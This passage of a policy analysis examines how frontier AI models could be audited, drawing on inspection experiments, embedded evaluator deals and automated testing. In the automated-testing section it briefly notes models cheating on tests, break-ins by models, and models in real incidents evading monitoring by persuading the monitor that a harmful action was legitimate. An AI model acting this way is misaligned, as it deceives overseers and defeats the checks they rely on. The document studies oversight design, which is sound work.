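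Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, therefore attaches liability to releasing an uncertified system, before any catastrophe occurs. Regulators could likewise fine a company for skipping a required evaluation, whether or not its AI model later did harm. But liability does not change the prize for winning the race, so a company that expected the winner to take everything might still accept the fine.

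## What experiments with inspections and audits have found

Inspection games assume that people weigh the chance of detection against the penalty. Several large field experiments have tested how people respond to inspections and audits in practice, though none involved AI. They took place in workplaces, factories and villages, where researchers could compare hundreds of similar sites.

### Random inspections of workplaces

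California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some employers for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Because the selection was random, later differences between the groups were probably due to the inspections.

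Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings, though a study of this size could have missed a small loss.

The main limit is that the study sampled only single-plant firms, according to a Harvard summary (2012). A company with many sites might apply the lessons of one inspection to all of them or fix only the inspected site. An AI developer with dozens of models could likewise correct every model after one audit, or only the audited one.

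### Choosing where to inspect

The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has also chosen some inspections at random, but from a list of workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average (Arnold Ventures, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*). Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. This was again a 9% reduction, which implies that a typical workplace on the list would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that period.

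Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. Choosing those where a visit was likely to prevent the most injuries could have prevented up to twice as many. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. A hundred random inspections prevent about 240 injuries, so a hundred well-chosen ones might prevent up to 480, as many as 200 random inspections would.

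The estimate comes from past data, so OSHA would have to adopt the method to find out whether the gain is real. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) urged it to do so in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. The Center for Progressive Reform warned in an older post that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow all the rules, and misses firms that underreport injuries or have hazards that haven't yet seriously hurt anyone.

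Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when a regulator gets more inspections but can't choose where to use them. According to J-PAL's summary of the design, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

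The number of inspections roughly doubled, but the plants complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The regulator also had poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have helped it choose which plants to inspect.

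This result suggests a possible weakness in the argument for fewer models. If developers released half as many, evaluators could spend twice as long on each, much as the experiment doubled visits to each plant. But if evaluators divided the extra time equally, they would spend much of it on models they had little reason to worry about. The comparison isn't exact, because the Gujarat inspectors made more visits rather than longer ones, and a longer evaluation can include kinds of tests that a shorter one leaves out.

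Random inspections worked better in the United States than in Gujarat, perhaps because the American studies compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, while the regulator in Gujarat was already visiting the worst plants often. A first inspection may achieve more than a second, which would favour testing more models lightly over testing a few for longer.

### Raising the chance of an audit

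Having fewer models would also raise each one's chance of an audit if the number of auditors stayed the same. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a much higher chance of an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 villages, officials learned before construction started that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

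To measure theft, engineers dug ten samples from each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken compared the road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during construction.

When an audit was certain, missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2%. In other versions of the analysis, the reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce missing spending, because the engineers measured the roads before the final audits. Villages already audited once during construction did not do significantly better than those still waiting for their first audit.

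Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, and seldom justified prosecuting anyone. The threat of an audit worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. In those villages, the share of spending that went missing fell to about 6%. Officials facing an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, because the auditors didn't check hiring. A developer whose models face government review only for hacking ability might similarly put less effort into its safeguards against biological weapons.

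Olken's result can be used to estimate roughly how much a higher chance of an audit helps. In the earlier example, going from twenty models to ten raised each one's chance of an audit from 25% to 50%. If the effect were proportional to the chance of an audit, an increase of that size would have reduced missing spending by about two percentage points. But Olken thought that a chance of 25% or 50% might already achieve most of the benefit. If so, reducing the number of models to raise the chance further would gain little.

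The experiment's main limit is that it happened only once. Auditors who return to the same village every year might become easier to bribe.

Olken also gave villagers anonymous comment forms for reporting problems. The forms seemed to reduce missing spending when schools handed them out, but had no effect when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who supported the project. AI developers' employees may know about problems that outside testers miss, and someone other than the company's management should probably run any system for reporting them.

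### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, many polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement there. The existing rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same plant and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would typically cost around $800 to do properly, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

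The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
3. Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned more.

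The researchers looked at how many readings fell just below the legal limit to see whether auditors were inventing results. The table gives the share of particle readings from chimney smoke that were between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded this limit, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

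Average pollution at plants under the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped.

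The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many were still above the limits. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Visits to slightly dirty plants seldom led to serious penalties, which also helps explain why doubling inspections achieved little.

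Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

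The existing system in Gujarat resembles the one Illinois has chosen for AI in SB 315, which requires large developers to retain their own auditors. An AI auditor may care more about its reputation than a small Indian audit firm does, but it also has far fewer possible clients, and would lose a fifth of its market if one of five developers dropped it.

Copying the rechecks would take fairly little staff time. If evaluators lightly tested 15 models a year, a second team could repeat the tests on three of them in 18 team-weeks, or about 8 to 14% of UK AISI's estimated capacity for testing particular models. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, whereas 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat in the first year. Auditors also need time to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such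 cases an auditor could keep the same client for longer than a year.

### How the PCAOB selects audits to inspect

American public companies still choose and pay the accountants who audit them. Since 2002, the law has required a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the accountants' work. *15 USC 7214* requires yearly inspections of firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies. The board generally inspects smaller firms at least once every three years, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). Eleven firms were large enough for yearly inspections at the end of 2020.

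Inspectors then review only some of each firm's audits, and the firm has no say in which ones. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that inspectors choose most of them by risk, considering factors such as the state of the client's industry, the partner in charge and the results of past inspections. They choose the rest at random so that firms can't predict the selection.

This mixture fits the evidence from Gujarat, where a regulator found more serious violations on visits it chose using its own judgement than on random visits. But the inspection results don't show how common faults are among all of a firm's audits, just as tax returns chosen by risk score don't show how common errors are among all returns. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures* warn that an inspection report gives no assurance that the rest of a firm's work is free of faults.

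A similar cycle could work for AI developers. The United States has few enough frontier firms that inspectors could visit all of them every year and choose which models to examine. Developers now largely decide which models outsiders see before release.

### Applying the results to AI models

The inspectors and auditors in these experiments had a legal right to enter, and most had the backing of a government that could impose penalties. In the year before the Gujarat audit experiment, the regulator cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants that later took part and submitted audits. As with bank supervision, these powers probably made the visits more effective than voluntary tests of AI models would be.

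The sites were also numerous and the harms common, so researchers could measure modest effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction in serious AI incidents from deeper evaluation, the figure for workplace injuries, researchers would need about 1,850 incidents among the models without it, even if the two groups of models were otherwise alike. About 70 of the dangerous American workplaces would have that many serious injuries in five years. Detecting a reduction of half would still take nearly 50 incidents. There have been far too few serious AI incidents for such a study, and a catastrophe that has never happened can't be studied this way at all. A limit on the number of models would make these studies even harder, because researchers would have fewer models to compare.

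The same shortage makes OSHA's targeting hard to copy. Johnson and colleagues trained their method on years of injury records. AI evaluators can rank models by their scores on tests of dangerous abilities, but they have few real incidents to check the ranking against. A model with an unfamiliar danger could rank low, like a workplace with a hazard that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

An audit of an AI model can be rechecked even if the model changes often, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the version that the first team tested and give it to a second team. Differences between their results would then come from the testing, apart from some randomness in the model's replies. The second team would still have to check whether customers were using the same version. A plant's pollution, by contrast, can change between an audit and a recheck, and plant managers knew when the auditor was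 coming, so they could run their pollution-control equipment that day.

Open-weight derivatives come closest to the conditions of these experiments, because they are numerous and anyone can test the public ones. A hosting site could test a few thousand, publish the results for a random half, and see whether publication led users to download fewer unsafe models or developers to fix them.

For frontier models, researchers could instead test the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI institute could make 40 copies of one model, hide a known fault in half of them, and give different teams one, five or twenty weeks to look for it. The results would replace the earlier calculation's guess that a team has about a 10% chance of finding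 a fault in its first week, and would show how quickly the benefit of extra weeks declines. However, deliberately planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

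## Ways to enlarge evaluation capacity

Evaluators could also spend longer on each model if there were more evaluators or if each could do more work. A developer can raise the limit on an evaluator's access in a day, but recruiting and training evaluators takes longer. Even with money from fees, the FDA took years to build up its staff of drug reviewers.

### Private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, to do much of the work, so that oversight doesn't depend entirely on the expertise governments can hire. Their four assurance levels are a way of stating how much confidence an audit justifies:

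| Level | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | When it might be feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Careless safety work, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the areas sampled, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
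| 3, high | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

These costs and dates are guesses from January 2026, and the last two dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the best available models. At $1 million each, second-level audits of five to ten American developers would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, no more than CAISI's budget.

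The supply of qualified people probably limits evaluation capacity more than money does. An audit needs experts in AI evaluation, security and company governance, and sometimes in biology or other specialised subjects. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire subcontractors for the parts its own staff can't do. Subcontracting could work soonest for information security, because many firms already test companies' defences against theft.

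### One audit for many models

A developer's procedures for testing and releasing models, and for protecting their weights, usually apply to many models, so auditors who check them don't have to start again with each release. At a second level of auditing, they would repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations to see whether its staff had done them as described.

If a team of five audits OpenAI for 17 weeks and runs light tests on five of its 26 named models, the work takes 17 + 30 = 47 team-weeks. Light tests of all 26 would take 156. The saving depends on OpenAI testing the other 21 models properly, which the audit is meant to establish.

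METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took even less time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is 5.5 team-weeks, slightly less than the earlier estimate for light tests of a single model. But the study covered only one question about the company, and the answer was very uncertain.

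An audit can also cover risks that no test of a finished model would reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many of these risks depend on a company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

How often auditors need to return depends on what they are checking. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing major training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring settings automatically. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level if the conditions behind it changed.

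Good procedures don't guarantee that each model is safe, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed in aviation. Auditors would have to combine checks of a company's practices with full evaluations of its most dangerous models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked with Anthropic's internal tools and systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The company instead lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their reasoning and conclusions.

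According to Akinai, Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and don't need approval to publish. If Anthropic removes something from their report, they can say publicly whether they agree with the removal. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has the same publication rights as the middle tier, along with access similar to an employee's.

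A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and work internally. Each assessor has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

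The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
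| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information and usually the models' design | Anything outside the agreed access | Anything outside the agreed access, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| What it can redact | Information in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

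All three evaluators can say publicly how the restrictions affected their work. This right is valuable because a redaction can remove the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion. If the evaluator says so, readers know that something is missing, even if only METR and Anthropic know what it was.

Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it agreed not to publish results about that model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. If models are more dangerous inside a company than after release, as Anthropic judges its own to be, this restriction will keep findings about the most important models from the public.

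Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that such conversations help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

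In September, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of that promise. He is right that the access falls short, but four months inside the company is far longer than evaluators usually get. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

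*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but for other findings it could let a company release a model before its customers hear about the problem.

Embedded work makes evaluators more productive, but it also leaves fewer of them for other work. Akinai reports that the six METR employees at Anthropic must not share what they learn with their colleagues. Embedded work also takes up developers' time. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff to arrange secure access and supervise a long visit, and suggest standard terms and a single contact person to reduce the work. They would also match access to need, with basic access for minor updates and the deepest access for models with a large jump in ability.

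### Public institutes and federally funded centres

National institutes could divide the testing of a model instead of each doing all of it. By the earlier estimate, a full evaluation in four areas takes 28 team-weeks. If one institute tested cyber abilities and autonomy while another tested biology and safeguards, each would need 14 team-weeks instead of 28.

Institutes that divided the tests between them would lose the chance to compare results, though a second institute could repeat a small part of the tests. A bigger obstacle is that governments have to trust each other with models and findings. As long as the American government keeps its cyber benchmark secret and wants to test new models before AISI does, the two countries' institutes may well duplicate work.

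The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors in the American review. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. The Defense Department would choose the centres, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision about each model.

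Using the suggested centres could add capacity faster than creating a new institute. They already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff who have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, which would be awkward in a 30-day review.

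The centres would be less independent of the government. The proposal is meant to provide a check on the NSA, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the people doing the checking. Giving another department a say in choosing them would reduce this problem.

### What testing costs, and who pays

Even a thorough audit is cheap compared with training a frontier model. The training run in the earlier example needed about 10,500 chips for 100 days, or 25 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $50 million, so a $1 million audit would add 2%. A run as large as Epoch AI's uncertain estimate for Grok 4 would cost about $700 million on the same assumptions, and the audit would add 0.14%. The real percentages are lower because developers also pay for researchers and many smaller experiments. The leading American models of 2026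 may have cost much more, but their developers haven't published how much compute they used.

Developers could therefore easily afford testing. But a company that expects to earn millions of dollars a day from a new model may mind a month's delay more than the auditor's bill.

Much of the embedded work is currently free to developers. Transluce, like METR, isn't taking payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. Taking no payment protects the evaluators' independence, but it means donors pay to examine some of the richest companies in the world, and donations may not grow as fast as the work.

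Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consulting company, on a much larger effort. Akinai reports that each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on evaluation, red-teaming and related work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISSI's budget, though some of it will presumably pay for its own staff. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, but says the money should eventually come from government or a fund with several contributors. Neither arrangement exists yet.

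A compulsory fee could create such a fund. A fee of 1% of the cost of a training run would raise $7 million from the $700 million run, enough for several second-level audits. An independent body could then choose and pay the auditors, much as researchers did in the Gujarat experiment. The fee would require a law, which, like the drug-fee law, should stop the government from cutting its own spending by the same amount.

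### Automated testing

AI systems already do much of the reading in evaluations, as when AISI monitors for cheating and Anthropic searches for break-ins by its models. Anthropic's first filter discarded 98% of the transcripts but still kept millions, nearly all of which must have been harmless, since the company described only four incidents.

False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose an AI auditor detects 60% of faulty models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, and a hosting site runs it on 44,000 models. These rates are invented. If 1% of the models are faulty, the auditor finds 264 of the 440 faulty models and raises 436 false alarms, so 38% of its warnings are correct. If only 0.1% are faulty, 6% of its warnings are correct, and people would have to examine hundreds of sound models to find about 26 faulty ones.

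With 15 frontier models a year, the same auditor would raise a false alarm about once every seven years, but it would miss 40% of the faulty models. Evaluators should therefore make it more sensitive, since they can check a few extra warnings by hand.

A second AI auditor helps less if it has the same weaknesses as the first. If two auditors each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If half of each auditor's misses are faults that neither can recognise, about 11% get past both. Two models from the same developer may miss the same faults because they learned from similar data and rewards. There is a similar risk when the tester is related to the model it tests, since a model trained to regard a certain shortcut as acceptable may not report it when another model takes it. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the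 time.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by using models from several developers and checking some results by hand. They would have less choice if only one or two developers remained. Counting only the number of models to test overlooks this disadvantage of concentration.

People also have to decide whether a test measures the right thing. Anthropic's August risk report used a benchmark of models' ability to act secretly as evidence about whether they could evade the company's monitoring. According to Akinai, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the benchmark was a poor proxy for that ability because it left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used such tactics in real incidents. An automated system could have run the benchmark perfectly without revealing this omission.

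Someone also has to know which records exist. Anthropic's first search left out the transcripts that contained the incident, so no reader, human or AI, could have found it in the results. Interviewing employees and deciding how much risk is acceptable will probably require people for even longer.

### Keeping new auditors competent and independent

If demand for audits grows faster than the number of experts, inexperienced firms may fill the gap with checklists. Developers might prefer this, because a shallow audit is cheaper and less likely to turn up anything embarrassing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

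Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and separate endorsements for specialised subjects. An accrediting body could test applicants on models with planted faults, as in the experiment suggested earlier, to see whether they can find problems as well as complete paperwork. They also propose that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Its inspectors would have to come from the same small group of experts as the auditors, so some people who could evaluate models would check evaluators instead.

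An auditor's independence is harder to protect when it has few clients. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor with no other business would get 20% of its fees from each of five frontier developers if they paid equally, and 50% from each if there were only two. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%. To address this, Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher threshold or having auditors also take work outside frontier AI.

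They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and public disclosure of financial ties. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in a company they audit. Other members of the team would only have to disclose theirs, because many experts hold shares in frontier AI companies and applying the rule to everyone could exclude too many of them.

Disclosure alone wouldn't remove an auditor's incentive to please a client. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't depend on the companies being audited. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, so this hasn't happened for one of the largest programmes. Until it does, rechecking a random sample of each auditor's work would be a relatively cheap safeguard.

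### Making the developer prove safety

Another way to save evaluators' time is to make developers prove that their models are safe. A developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and evaluators would look for errors in it instead of building it themselves. NuScale's reactor gives a rough idea of how much time this could save. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent about one hour reviewing the application for every eight hours the company said it spent preparing it.

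An external review of a single risk report can take a lot of work. Anthropic sent the biosecurity group SecureBio an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of further material, then answered more than 70 questions over two months. The review covered only chemical and biological risks. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk from known weapons was very small but not negligible.

Reviewers also have to look for what the developer left out. A company tends to collect evidence that supports a release, and its staff may not think of the danger that an outsider would test first. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what they couldn't see, as financial auditors may do. Companies would then have a reason to share more, and evaluators wouldn't have to prove that anything was wrong.

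A strict burden of proof could block models that are probably safe. Anthropic's August risk report would probably have failed under such a rule, because Jurkovic and colleagues found its evidence inadequate even though they agreed with its conclusion. Such a strict burden might be reasonable for a model that could cause a catastrophe but excessive for a minor update.

The rule would also have to specify whether a model whose proof nobody has had time to check must be kept off the market, as a new medicine would be, or can go on sale without an independent check, as the EU Code allows.
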